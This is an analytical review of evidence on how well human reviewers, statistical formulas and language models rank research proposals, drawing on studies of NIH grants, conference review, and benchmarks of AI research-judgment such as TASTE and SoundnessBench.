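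The historian of science Thomas Kuhn describes this situation in "Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice", a lecture published in 1977. He lists five criteria for a good theory: accuracy, consistency, scope, simplicity and fruitfulness. Scientists who share all five can still choose different theories, because they may apply a criterion differently or give the criteria different weights when these conflict. They could disagree about simplicity, for example, because Copernicus's astronomy explained the planets' broad motions more simply than Ptolemy's but was no simpler to calculate with. Kuhn concludes that the criteria work as values, which influence a choice without determining it. He also sees an advantage in this, because if every scientist followed the same formula, they would all take up or drop a new theory at the same moment, and nobody would develop it while it still looked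 weak.

Kuhn was writing about existing theories, but people choosing projects have even less evidence to go on. His argument doesn't refute the strong claim, because a laboratory can fix its weights and the formula then gives a definite order. It does imply that the criteria don't supply the weights, so whoever sets them is exercising taste, though only once and not for every proposal. But one set of weights may not suit every proposal. When Baig and colleagues asked AI safety researchers to score proposals, they told them to average the marks for the research question and the approach, but to lean towards whichever mattered more in that area.

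Asking for rankings on each criterion instead of marks is also risky. Suppose three proposals rank A, B, C on importance, B, C, A on tractability and C, A, B on novelty. A ranks above B on two of the three criteria, B above C on two, and C above A on two, so majority rule gives no consistent order. Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, connects Kuhn's problem to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow. The theorem implies that any method of combining such rankings that meets a few mild conditions must let a single criterion decide everything. Marks avoid this result because they record the size of the differences, but only if a point of importance is comparable with a point of novelty.

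### Simple formulas against experts

The case for formulas comes mainly from psychology. In 1954 Paul Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared experts' predictions, such as which parolees would reoffend, with those of simple statistical rules. The experts did better in at most one. Later work showed that a formula fitted to a person's judgments could be more accurate than that person. Lewis Goldberg used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists and trainees, who had each read the personality-test results of 861 patients and judged whether each patient was neurotic or psychotic. He fitted a linear formula to each person's judgments. On average the formulas' answers correlated at 0.31 with the actual diagnoses, and the judges' own at 0.28. Each formula was derived only from the judge's own judgments, but it applied the judge's weights in the same way to every patient.

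Robyn Dawes found a larger gap in a setting closer to research, admission to a graduate programme at the University of Oregon. The committee's ratings correlated at 0.19 with the ratings that faculty later gave the students. An equally weighted sum of test scores, grades and the quality of the applicant's college correlated at 0.48. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing what to look at but poor at combining it. The inputs in these studies were mostly objective, but Hillel Einhorn showed in 1972 that expert judgments can also be used as inputs. Pathologists rated biopsies from patients with Hodgkin's disease on nine features and on overall severity. Their overall ratings didn't predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined their ratings of the nine features did.

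Equal weights work well when good candidates tend to be good on every criterion, because any positive weights then produce nearly the same ranking. They are less reliable for proposals like A and B, where judges have to trade one criterion against another. Such trade-offs are probably common among finalists, since a panel has already dropped the proposals that are weak on everything.

Meehl recognised that a formula can also miss a decisive fact. If it predicts that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but the professor has just broken a leg, one should ignore the prediction. Similarly, one should override a proposal's score if its test data has leaked into its training data. But people who are allowed to override a formula tend to find too many exceptions, and so they predict less accurately than the formula does.

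In 2009 Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who had long disagreed about expert intuition, set out two conditions for trusting it. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen, and the expert must have had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Firefighters and chess players can meet both conditions, but stock pickers and long-term political forecasters usually cannot. Kahneman and Klein also warned that an expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether the conditions hold.

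By that standard, choosing a research direction looks more like picking stocks. Results take years, rejected projects yield none, and people argue about whether finished projects succeeded. Someone who runs several small experiments a day gets much better feedback, so intuition about the next experiment may deserve more trust than intuition about the next five years. But slow feedback also makes it hard to build a formula. A laboratory has few records comparable to the grades and later ratings that Oregon had for its students, and its scores for importance and novelty are themselves intuitions. Using Dawes's equal weights also requires knowing whether each criterion should count for or against a proposal, which is uncertain for tractability. The psychological evidence therefore gives good reason to distrust directors who believe they weigh everything together, but it doesn't show that a formula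 would have good enough inputs to choose research better than they do.

### How far reviewers agree

One test of those inputs is whether different reviewers supply the same ones. The usual measure of this agreement is reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between proposals. If one reviewer's score has reliability *r*, the average of *n* reviewers' scores has reliability *nr*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*). Reliability also limits accuracy. If reviewers are interchangeable, the correlation between their average score and any later outcome cannot exceed the square root of that average's reliability.

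Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, re-created the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score. One of the researchers told Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, that each reviewer did this consistently but differently from the others. This is roughly what one would expect if judges used the same criteria but weighted them differently.

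The agreement was zero partly because NIH had funded all 25 applications in the study, so the reviewers were trying to tell apart proposals that were all good. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, analysed 2,076 NIH applications of every quality and estimated a reliability of 0.34 for one reviewer and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the best 69% or less, the estimate fell to zero. The reviewers were no noisier, but the remaining applications differed less in quality. Reviewers can therefore separate good proposals from bad ones fairly well, but they are bad at separating good from very good, which is what a funder needs if it can afford only the top fifth.

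*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar result. Pairs of reviewers agreed about whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but for only 33–35% of the best ones, and more expert pairs did not agree more often. Chance may explain part of that gap, since reviewers are more likely to agree by chance on whichever side of the funding line most applications fall.

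Splitting the judgment into criteria doesn't seem to help reviewers agree. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations*, had 412 scientists score 48 NIH proposals, with about 26 reviewers for each. For overall impact, the average of three reviewers had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 reviewers to reach 0.5. For significance, the criterion nearest to importance, it would take 17 to 21 reviewers to reach 0.5. The most reliable criterion was the quality of the investigator, at about 0.3 with three reviewers, perhaps because anyone can count publications and past grants. Forscher and colleagues point out that such counting can be reliable without being valid. Their proposals, like Pier's, were mostly good, which probably lowered all these figures. But Erosheva and colleagues cite Australian evidence that reviewers agree no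 better on originality or methodology than on overall merit, and sometimes worse.

The largest recent study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), suggests that differences in strictness explain little of the disagreement between reviewers. It analysed 89,284 reviews from four Norwegian funders and found that the reliability of a single review ranged from 0.18 to 0.29. Stable differences between reviewers accounted for 3.1% of the variation in disagreement, and correcting every score for its reviewer's leniency would have reduced disagreement by about 1.5%. Most of the variation came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications. Random noise could produce this pattern, but so could lasting differences in how reviewers weight the criteria. A reviewer who always values importance over tractability would score some proposals generously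 and others harshly, and so appear neither strict nor lenient overall.

By contrast, *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a large study of a European fellowship scheme, found very high agreement among groups of about three experts, but most of the proposals got high scores. Agreement can mislead in such cases, because reviewers who give every proposal a 5 out of 7 agree perfectly without ranking any proposal above another. Hesselberg and colleagues found that the funder whose reviewers' scores were closest together also had the lowest reliability, because nearly all its applications got similar scores.

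### Two committees for the same papers

NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees to measure how often they would reach different decisions on the same paper. In 2014 the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26%. In 2021 they disagreed on 203 of 882, or 23%, as Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. Committees that accepted papers at random at the same rate would have disagreed on 35%.

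These percentages make the disagreement look small because both committees rejected most papers. Of the papers that one committee accepted in 2021, the other rejected 50.6%, compared with about 77% if decisions were random. The 2014 figure was 49.5%. The committees agreed least on which papers to pick for special presentations. They chose 29 and 25, with only three in common. They also disagreed on papers that were not borderline. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous, but they reached opposite decisions.

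The reviewers read finished papers with results, which should be easier to judge than proposals. Beygelzimer and colleagues found in a survey that even co-authors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021), Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, who chaired the 2014 conference, attribute the inconsistency to subjectivity in reviewers' assessments.

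All this counts against relying on any one person's scores, but it applies equally to a research director's judgment, and averaging many reviewers' scores may be a cheap way to do as well as a director. Low agreement does make the scores hard to check, because no single expert's opinion can serve as the right answer.

### TASTE

Baig and colleagues had to solve this problem before they could test AI models against human judgment. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The whole process took them about ten minutes per proposal.

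Before discussion, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers from the other pair shared the preference only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% among preferences held with strong confidence. Both steps were needed, since agreement was 49% after discussion without the confidence filter and 59% for strongly confident preferences before discussion. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave just 57%, so discussion seems to have added something that averaging didn't. The 68% figure is based on only about sixty comparisons.

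Asking researchers outside the conversation was an important precaution, because panel members can persuade one another without coming any closer to what another panel would decide. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) summarises an earlier experiment with NIH applications in which discussion raised agreement within panels from 0.08 to 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between different panels after discussion was −0.05.

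For the final benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and let no proposal appear more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. They estimate that an expert would pick the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best of 19 AI models, Anthropic's Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, and the worst 41%. With so few pairs, each model's figure is uncertain by about ten points either way, and the other 18 models were within the range of chance. The comparison also favours the humans somewhat, because they had discussed the proposals with a colleague and the models had not.

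Fable 5 was only slightly more accurate when it compared two proposals side by side (60%) than when it scored each one separately (58%). This is weak evidence that proposals can be judged separately, because a judge not far above chance has little accuracy to lose. Side-by-side comparison also introduces errors, since some models' stated probabilities moved by as much as 25 percentage points when the two proposals swapped places.

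The human figures are better evidence. To estimate the 77%, Baig and colleagues in effect had different people score the two proposals in each pair and checked which scored higher. For pairs written for different research questions, these separate scores matched the benchmark's preference 76% of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%. So separate scores from different people recovered most of a confident expert's clear preferences. The benchmark couldn't have detected the failures in the pilot and overlap examples, because it derives each preference from scores for the individual proposals, and nobody asked which two would be best to fund together.

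### Why the researchers disagreed

Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had Fable 5 sort 129 disagreements by their main cause. In 23% the researchers had different empirical expectations, for example about how well a technique would generalise. In 21% they valued importance, tractability and novelty differently for a particular proposal or disagreed about how to combine them. Fable 5 attributed 17% to misreadings, 9% to ignorance of earlier work, 6% to confusing text, and the rest to unclear research questions or other causes.

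Better reading and a literature search might therefore remove about a third of the disagreements. Differences in weights are the problem Kuhn described, and a laboratory could settle them by imposing one set of weights. Different expectations were the largest of the named causes, and neither agreed weights nor finer criteria would resolve them, because judges would still have to predict whether a technique generalises. Researchers form such expectations partly by running experiments, which fits the view that taste depends on doing the work.

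The models appear to weigh the criteria differently from the researchers. In a separate test, Baig and colleagues asked five models which proposal in each pair was more important, which more tractable and which more novel. Fable 5's importance judgments correlated at 0.75 with its own overall preferences but at only 0.23 with the researchers' preferences. Its novelty judgments correlated at only 0.12 with its own preferences but at 0.36 with the researchers'. Its novelty judgments therefore held some information about what the researchers valued, but Fable 5 made little use of it when choosing. This resembles what Dawes found in people, and suggests that a formula giving novelty more weight might predict the researchers' preferences better than the model's overall choice does. Nobody has yet tested such a formula on new proposals.

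Anyone combining the criteria into one score would have to be careful with tractability, because the researchers tended to prefer proposals that the models rated less tractable, with correlations between −0.29 and −0.42. Ambitious proposals are often harder to finish, and the instructions had told the researchers not to worry much about whether a project would fit the available time, so they probably didn't dislike feasible work. Someone who followed Dawes and simply added up the three criteria would have counted tractability in the wrong direction for predicting these researchers' choices.

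### Judging soundness on its own

Soundness should be the easiest criterion to separate, because one can judge whether an experiment could test its hypothesis without judging the hypothesis's importance. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SoundnessBench* with 1,099 proposals. They reconstructed the proposals from papers submitted to ICLR, another machine-learning conference, and left out all results. They labelled each proposal sound or unsound according to the original reviewers' soundness scores, and kept only papers whose reviewers broadly agreed and whose average soundness score wasn't in the middle of the scale. Twelve language models then judged the proposals.

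The models approved too many unsound proposals, accepting 74.0% of them on average, along with 91.8% of the sound ones. When told to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they accepted only 19.9% of the unsound proposals, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal. The original reviewers had seen results that the models had not, so Ho and colleagues also had machine-learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals from the plans alone. Under the ordinary instructions, the models still accepted 64.8% of the proposals these researchers judged unsound.

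Sound proposals were 18 percentage points more likely than unsound ones to win approval under the ordinary instructions, and 16 points more likely under the strict ones. The stricter wording mainly changed how readily the models approved proposals and did little to help them tell the two groups apart. A general tendency to approve matters less for ranking than for a yes-or-no decision, because raising every score equally leaves the order unchanged. Some models separated the groups much better than average. GPT-5.4 had a gap of 39 points under the ordinary instructions, and Claude Opus 4.6 had about the same gap under the strict ones. GPT-5.4 can also recognise a glaring flaw. Its approval rate fell from 77% to 1% when the researchers planted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment in 100 sound proposals.

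Funders have begun to use language models in reviewing. Sandström and Thelwall (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?*, compared several models with the expert reviewers of Swedish medical fellowship applications from 1994. The models did worse than the experts, but Sandström and Thelwall suggest the models might still help screen out weak applications or break ties. Breaking ties carries little risk, since human reviewers hardly agree about the best proposals, and Forscher and colleagues discuss drawing lots among proposals that pass a basic check. Screening is riskier because it replaces human reviewers where they agree most, and the models tested in *SoundnessBench* either let most unsound proposals through or rejected most of the sound ones.

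## Whether rankings made before the work predict its results

Low agreement limits how accurate reviewers' scores can be, but reviewers can also agree because they share a mistake. If difficult mathematics impresses most of them, they will prefer the more mathematical of two proposals whether or not it works. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers to predict which of two AI methods had worked better, and mathematical complexity often misled them into choosing the worse one.

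Five researchers judged each pair of methods. On average, a researcher agreed with the majority 75% of the time, not much more than the roughly 69% expected if all five had tossed coins. The majority was right only 49% of the time. To find out how well a ranking predicts results, somebody has to carry out the proposals and compare their results with the ranking.

### Missing results for rejected proposals

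A funder usually has results only for the projects it paid for, and this can make good scores look worse than they are. The funded projects all scored well, so their scores differ little, and other causes account for more of the differences in their results. If scores and results both follow a bell curve, a correlation of *r* among all proposals becomes

*r*′ = *ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²)

among the funded ones. Here *u* is the spread (standard deviation) of the funded projects' scores divided by the spread of all the scores. Suppose *r* is 0.5 and the funder takes the top fifth. Then *u* is about 0.47 and *r*′ is 0.26. The same scores explain 25% of the variation in results among all proposals, but only 7% among the funded ones.

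Following up rejected applicants would make the scores look more predictive than they are, because those applicants have less money to work with and so tend to produce less. An unbiased test requires carrying out proposals regardless of their scores. Few funders can afford that, so most of the evidence comes from weaker designs.

### NIH scores and later citations

NIH gives each application a percentile score that compares it with others reviewed by the same committee. The best score is 0, and NIH mostly funds applications in order of score. In 2015 two economists published an analysis of 137,215 grants that NIH had funded between 1980 and 2008. They compared grants that the same committee had reviewed in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's earlier publications, grants, career stage and institution. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 points) was associated with 15%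 fewer citations, 7% fewer publications, 14% fewer patents and 22% fewer publications in the most-cited 0.1%. Before the economists adjusted for the applicants' records, the difference in citations was 20%, so those records explained only part of it.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) re-examined the same data and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything worse. Among these, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in citations. If NIH had funded only the better-scoring half, a grant from the more-cited half would have had a 58% chance of being funded, compared with 50% in a lottery. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17% produced no citations.

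Both findings can be true. Fang and colleagues estimate that a grant gets nearly 10 fewer citations on average for each percentile point its score worsens, or about 96 fewer for a gap of ten points. But the standard deviation among individual grants is roughly 600 citations, so it is hard to predict from a ten-point gap which of two grants will be cited more. The economists tested whether better scores go with better results on average, and with so many grants even a weak link shows up clearly. Fang and colleagues tested whether scores can tell good grants from slightly better ones. Their 1% probably understates the reviewers' insight somewhat, because they used a narrow range of scores, which weakens any correlation, and pooled fields and years with different citation habits.

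The larger sample also shows how selection can distort the relationship between scores and results. About 1% of its grants had scores worse than 50, and among these, grants with worse scores tended to receive more citations. NIH staff had funded these applications out of order, presumably because they saw merit that the committee had missed. People who override a formula usually do worse than the formula, but these officials seem to have chosen well, perhaps because they made exceptions so rarely.

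Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of proposals and leave the choice among them to chance or policy. *Research Funding*, an article arguing for a partial lottery, notes that two smaller NIH analyses, one of more than 400 grants and one of 1,492, also found little predictive power.

### Predicting which of two methods works better

AI research gives quicker and less disputable results than medicine, because researchers often test competing methods on the same benchmarks. Wen and colleagues took pairs of methods from conference papers, with both methods in a pair tested in the same paper on at least three benchmarks. The task was to predict which method had won on more benchmarks from descriptions that left out the results. The correct answer doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the proposals, unlike in TASTE, which compares models with researchers' preferences.

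Wen and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 such pairs and gave it a program that found and summarised earlier papers. They tested it on 1,585 pairs in which at least one method had appeared after the model's own training data ended. It was right on 77% of them, compared with about 52% before it was trained on the 6,000 pairs.

Each model was given every pair of methods twice, in opposite orders, and was scored as right only if it picked the winner both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, while guessing once per pair and repeating the answer would score 50%. Wen and colleagues describe the untrained models as no better than random guessing, but the models may have some ability that these scores don't show. For example, a model that answered consistently on 70% of pairs and scored 52% overall would be right on about three-quarters of the consistent pairs.

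Authors tend to publish a method because it beat its rivals, so a judge could also score well just by spotting the authors' own method. Wen and colleagues tested for this by comparing pairs in which the newer method had won with pairs in which it had lost, and the trained system did about equally well on both. Adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing methods also made little difference. The system tended to prefer more complex and specialised methods, and its accuracy fell to about 61% on pairs where this preference favoured the wrong answer.

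The comparison with human experts covered 45 pairs about natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. The majority vote of five researchers was right on 22 pairs, and the trained system was right on 29. The researchers had the easier scoring rule, since they didn't have to give the same answer again with the pair in reverse order. But with only 45 pairs, each success rate is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, so much of the system's lead could be luck. The researchers also spent only nine minutes on each judgment, much less than a research director would spend on a serious choice.

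In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger collection of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards, which list the scores of many methods on one benchmark. They trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on most of the pairs and tested it on 869 pairs of methods that it hadn't seen in training. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 77.1%, under the same rule about reversing the order. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 reached 61.1% without this training.

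The trained model did much worse on unfamiliar material. Mule and colleagues assembled another 705 pairs from fields such as speech synthesis and molecular chemistry, all from papers published in 2024 or later. The model that had scored 77.1% on the original pairs got 46% on these, the same as GPT-5. The best of the other trained versions got 49%. Some of the drop may be because the new pairs included near-ties, which Mule and colleagues had excluded from the original pairs. But the original test methods came from the same period as the training methods, and largely from the same leaderboards, so the model could have learned which kinds of method tend to win there. One version came to justify its choices on the grounds that the winner was more recent, although the descriptions contained no dates.

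A model trained on thousands of past comparisons gets prompt feedback on many similar judgments, which no human reviewer gets. This largely meets Kahneman and Klein's conditions for trusting intuition, at least while new proposals resemble old ones. But a good ranking helps a research director most when the new proposals are unlike the old ones.

### Forecasting the size of a result

A team that knows only which of two projects is better can decide which to run first, but not whether either is worth running. Weitzman's score, *V* − *c*/*p*, depends on how large the payoff is compared with the cost, so the team cannot compute it from the order of the payoffs alone.

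In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 ideas for changing programs written for eight past machine-learning competitions, then trained and scored the changed programs. Five models predicted each new numerical score from a description of the task, the current program and its score, the idea, and the altered code. Bansal and colleagues analysed 269 of the ideas and measured every change in score in standard deviations of the actual score changes on the same task.

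Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best. Its predictions shared about half their variation with the results (*R*² = 0.49), and it got the direction of the change right for 82% of the ideas. The weakest model, Kimi K3, had an *R*² of 0.13 and got 69% of the directions right. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, under simple assumptions, running the idea a model ranks highest captures a fraction √*R*² of the gain from the best idea available, or about 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

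These figures are probably higher than a real team would see. To get a balanced sample, Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to make the score worse. A real team chooses among ideas that are all supposed to help, which are harder to tell apart because they differ less, as with funded grants. Accuracy also varied widely between tasks. The *R*² for Opus 5.5 was 0.94 on identifying toxic comments but 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, and a team starting on a new problem wouldn't know which of these tasks its problem resembled.

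Bansal and colleagues report that every model underestimated large changes. Where an idea improved the score by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 had typically predicted about 1.2, a slope of 0.61. But a team deciding what to run has only the prediction, so it needs the slope in the other direction, which gives the average result for a given prediction. That slope is *R*² divided by the first slope, or 0.49/0.61 = 0.80. So when Opus 5.5 predicts an improvement of 1, the average result is about 0.8, and its predictions are, if anything, too large. Shrinking every prediction by a fifth wouldn't change the ranking, but taking the predictions at face value could lead a team to run experiments that aren't worth running. For example, a prediction of 1 would wrongly seem to justify an experiment that is worth running only if the improvement is at least 0.9.

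The models' accuracy also depended on what they read. When Bansal and colleagues removed the altered code and left only the written idea, the three strongest models did worse, though most of the differences were within the margin of error. Wen and colleagues had earlier tested GPT-4.1 on 600 of their pairs. It was right on 42% unaided, 39% when it also read the abstracts of related papers, and 53% when it read summaries of the full papers. A low score may therefore result from too little information as well as from poor judgment.

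### Citations as a measure of success

Most research questions have no leaderboard, and citations are the most common substitute. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to pick the more-cited of two papers from their titles, abstracts and publication dates. The dataset contained 720,341 pairs of papers from the same field and period, in which one had received significantly more citations than the other. The best model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right on 81.6%. The best model did equally well on papers published in 2025, after the period covered by its training pairs. Training also improved accuracy on pairs linked to the same academic and on pairs about closely similar topics, so the model had not just learned to recognise famous authors or fashionable subjects.

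Yet an abstract usually reports what the researchers found. A judge who reads that a method halved the cost of training a model already knows part of the outcome, so the judge isn't ranking a proposal. Another group of researchers tried to remove this advantage in a much smaller test. They took 38 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning (training through rewards), had a model reduce each to its core idea without the results, and asked several models which ideas would gain citations fastest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally poorly. When Gemini 2.5 Pro read the full introductions and methods sections, which often discuss the results, its ranking correlated at 0.525 with the actual citation ranking.

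The small test was also harder in other ways. All 38 papers came from the same three months, dealt with the same narrow topic and already had at least 20 citations, so there was less to tell them apart. The difference between the two tests therefore doesn't show how much of Tong and colleagues' accuracy comes from results in the abstracts. Repeating their test with the results removed from the abstracts would show this.

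Even a perfect forecast of citations would not fully predict a paper's value. Researchers cite papers they built on, but they also cite papers because they used the data, needed a standard method to beat, or wanted to acknowledge a popular topic. Tong and colleagues point out that some papers with great potential attract few citations at first. Their model, trained only on citations, also picked the paper with more online attention 86% of the time and the one with better review scores 88.5% of the time. Research may score well on all three measures because it is good or because it suits current interests.

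*LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses a different substitute: where a paper was published and how prestigious the journal was. It reports that leading models predict this at near chance when researchers only give them criteria to apply. But a journal's decision reflects what editors and referees thought of a paper, so a model that predicts it accurately has learned to match their judgments.

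Tong and colleagues then trained a second model to propose ideas that their citation model would rank highly. Three other language models rated its ideas above those of the untrained version about four times out of five. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, so this result, too, is evidence only of agreement between judges.

### What happened when researchers carried the ideas out

The clearest warning about ranking untested ideas comes from two studies by the same Stanford group. In the first, researchers and an AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet each proposed new ways of prompting language models. Reviewers who didn't know the source of each idea rated the agent's ideas higher. In the second, *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 researchers each carried out one of the ideas, assigned at random.

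Nineteen of the ideas came from people and 24 from the agent. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each idea, then wrote a short paper. They could change details such as the datasets, but not the proposed method. Fifty-eight reviewers then scored the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. The average scores, out of 10, were as follows.

| Measure | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
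|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas scored higher than the human ideas on all four measures at first, but lower on all four by the end. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas on every measure. The human ideas' final lead is less certain. It is statistically significant on three measures if each review counts separately, but on none if each idea counts once. Counting each idea once is safer because reviews of the same idea are not independent.

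The reviewers' comments help explain the fall. Those who read only the proposals often assumed the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper for any conference if the experiments succeeded, but that this was "entirely dependent on how the experiments turn out". In the notation used earlier, such a reviewer scores *V*, the payoff from success, instead of *pV*. Asking about success separately didn't fix this, since the first reviewers also estimated how effective each method would be, and for the AI ideas that estimate fell by 1.9 points once there were results.

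Reviewers of the finished papers also noticed weaknesses that hadn't been apparent in the proposals, such as high running costs and missing comparisons with earlier methods. Some plans had been unrealistic. Six of the AI ideas included human evaluation, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. One AI idea relied on a set of ethical dilemmas that didn't exist. Si and colleagues found that leaving out the six ideas whose evaluations had changed didn't affect their conclusions.

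The early scores also did little to help choose among ideas from the same source. The correlation between an idea's overall scores before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. For excitement about the AI ideas it was −0.32, so proposals rated more exciting tended to become papers rated less exciting. These figures are very uncertain because each group had only about twenty ideas, and disagreement among reviewers would have moved them closer to zero even if the early scores had been informative.

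Ideas from current models may survive testing better than those from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which dates from 2024. But human experts overrated its ideas, and a better idea generator wouldn't make them better at judging. Wen and colleagues' trained system did somewhat better on unpublished projects from the same study. It predicted whether the new method would beat an existing one in 33 cases and was right in 21. The sample is small, and always predicting that the existing method would win might have worked as well if most of the new methods failed.

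### Running every proposal whatever its rank

Kanke had an executor attempt every experiment to avoid the problem of missing results. Six models each read seven NLP papers from August and September 2026 and proposed five experiments per paper, once working alone and once as a team of copies. One attempt produced nothing, which left 83 sets of five, or 415 experiments. Before any of them ran, each agent ranked the five experiments in its set, named a threshold each result might pass, and gave the probability of passing it. The executor had up to 45 minutes on one GPU for each experiment, and all but three of the 415 delivered a result.

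Three language models then audited the results. They judged 194 of the experiments to be sound, valuable and new. They also ranked the five experiments in each set by research value. Kanke found that their top choice matched the agent's first choice in 38% of the sets, while a random pick would match in 20%.

Picking the experiment the agent had written down first matched the auditors' favourite only 3 percentage points less often than the agent's own first choice did (95% confidence interval from 15 points less often to 8 points more often). In 47% of the sets, the two picks were the same experiment. The agents' explicit ranking may therefore have added nothing to the order in which they wrote the ideas down, despite their apparent modest skill at ranking. Their first choices were also no more likely than a random pick to be sound, valuable and new.

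The experiments written first were often the obvious ones. Kanke had asked all six models to list the follow-ups they would expect from each paper, and 61% of the experiments written first were on at least one of these lists, compared with 35% of those written fifth. The auditors, which are also language models, ranked obvious follow-ups higher too, so some of the 38% could come from a preference that agents and auditors share. No human checked the labels, and two of the three auditors were among the models being tested, so the study can't fully separate accuracy from agreement between models.

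The agents also favoured experiments that were likely to pass their own thresholds. Their first choices passed 47% of the time and their last choices 29%. But passing is a weak indicator of an experiment's worth. Four sets included nearly the same experiment on whether a model's own errors do more harm than random ones. In three of them, the threshold was a difference of 5 percentage points and the experiment passed. In the fourth, the threshold was 8 points and it failed. All three reviewing models still read all four results as support for the hypothesis. Half of the sound experiments that missed their thresholds still gave informative evidence, mostly against the hypothesis. An agent that ranks by the chance of passing will give a low rank to the kind of risky project that Weitzman's rule sometimes puts first.

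Kanke measured the forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the result passed and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecast of 0.7 for a result that passes scores 0.09. The agents averaged 0.192. Forecasting the average pass rate from the other papers for every experiment would have scored 0.240, so the agents' forecasts had some predictive value. But fresh copies of the same models, given only the paper and the five written descriptions, scored just 0.006 worse than the agents, well within the margin of error. Averaging the forecasts of all six models' copies gave a score of 0.179, better than the agents' own.

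This result fits the strong claim, because reading the code and searching the literature gave the agents no measurable advantage over a judge who had only the text. It is a fairly easy case for the claim, though, because the agents had not yet run anything and so had no failed attempts to draw on. The descriptions also had to be complete enough for a separate executor to follow, and Kanke acknowledges that this requirement may have produced part of the result.

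### What this much accuracy is worth

One can roughly compare these findings by estimating how much better than average the top-ranked of five projects would turn out. If scores and outcomes follow bell curves, it would be 1.16*r* standard deviations better, where *r* is the correlation between scores and outcomes and 1.16 is how many standard deviations the best of five typically lies above the average. A judge who only picks the better of two projects is correct in a share ½ + arcsin(*r*)/π of cases, so 63.6% correct corresponds to an *r* of about 0.41.

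| Ranking | Correlation *r* | Gain from taking the top one of five |
|---|---|---|
| NIH scores of 20 or better (Fang and colleagues) | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Reviewers' scores for human ideas (Si and colleagues) | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Reviewers' scores for AI ideas (Si and colleagues) | −0.09 | −0.11 |
| Trained model on 33 unpublished projects (Wen and colleagues) | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 on changes to programs (Bansal and colleagues) | 0.70 | 0.81 |
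| A perfect ranking | 1.00 | 1.16 |

The rows use different measures of success, and the estimates from smaller samples could easily be off by 0.3 or more. The ranking is most accurate when the change is small and specific, the judge can see the code, and the result is a single number. It is least accurate for whole projects that experts have already judged to be good, or that nobody has tried.

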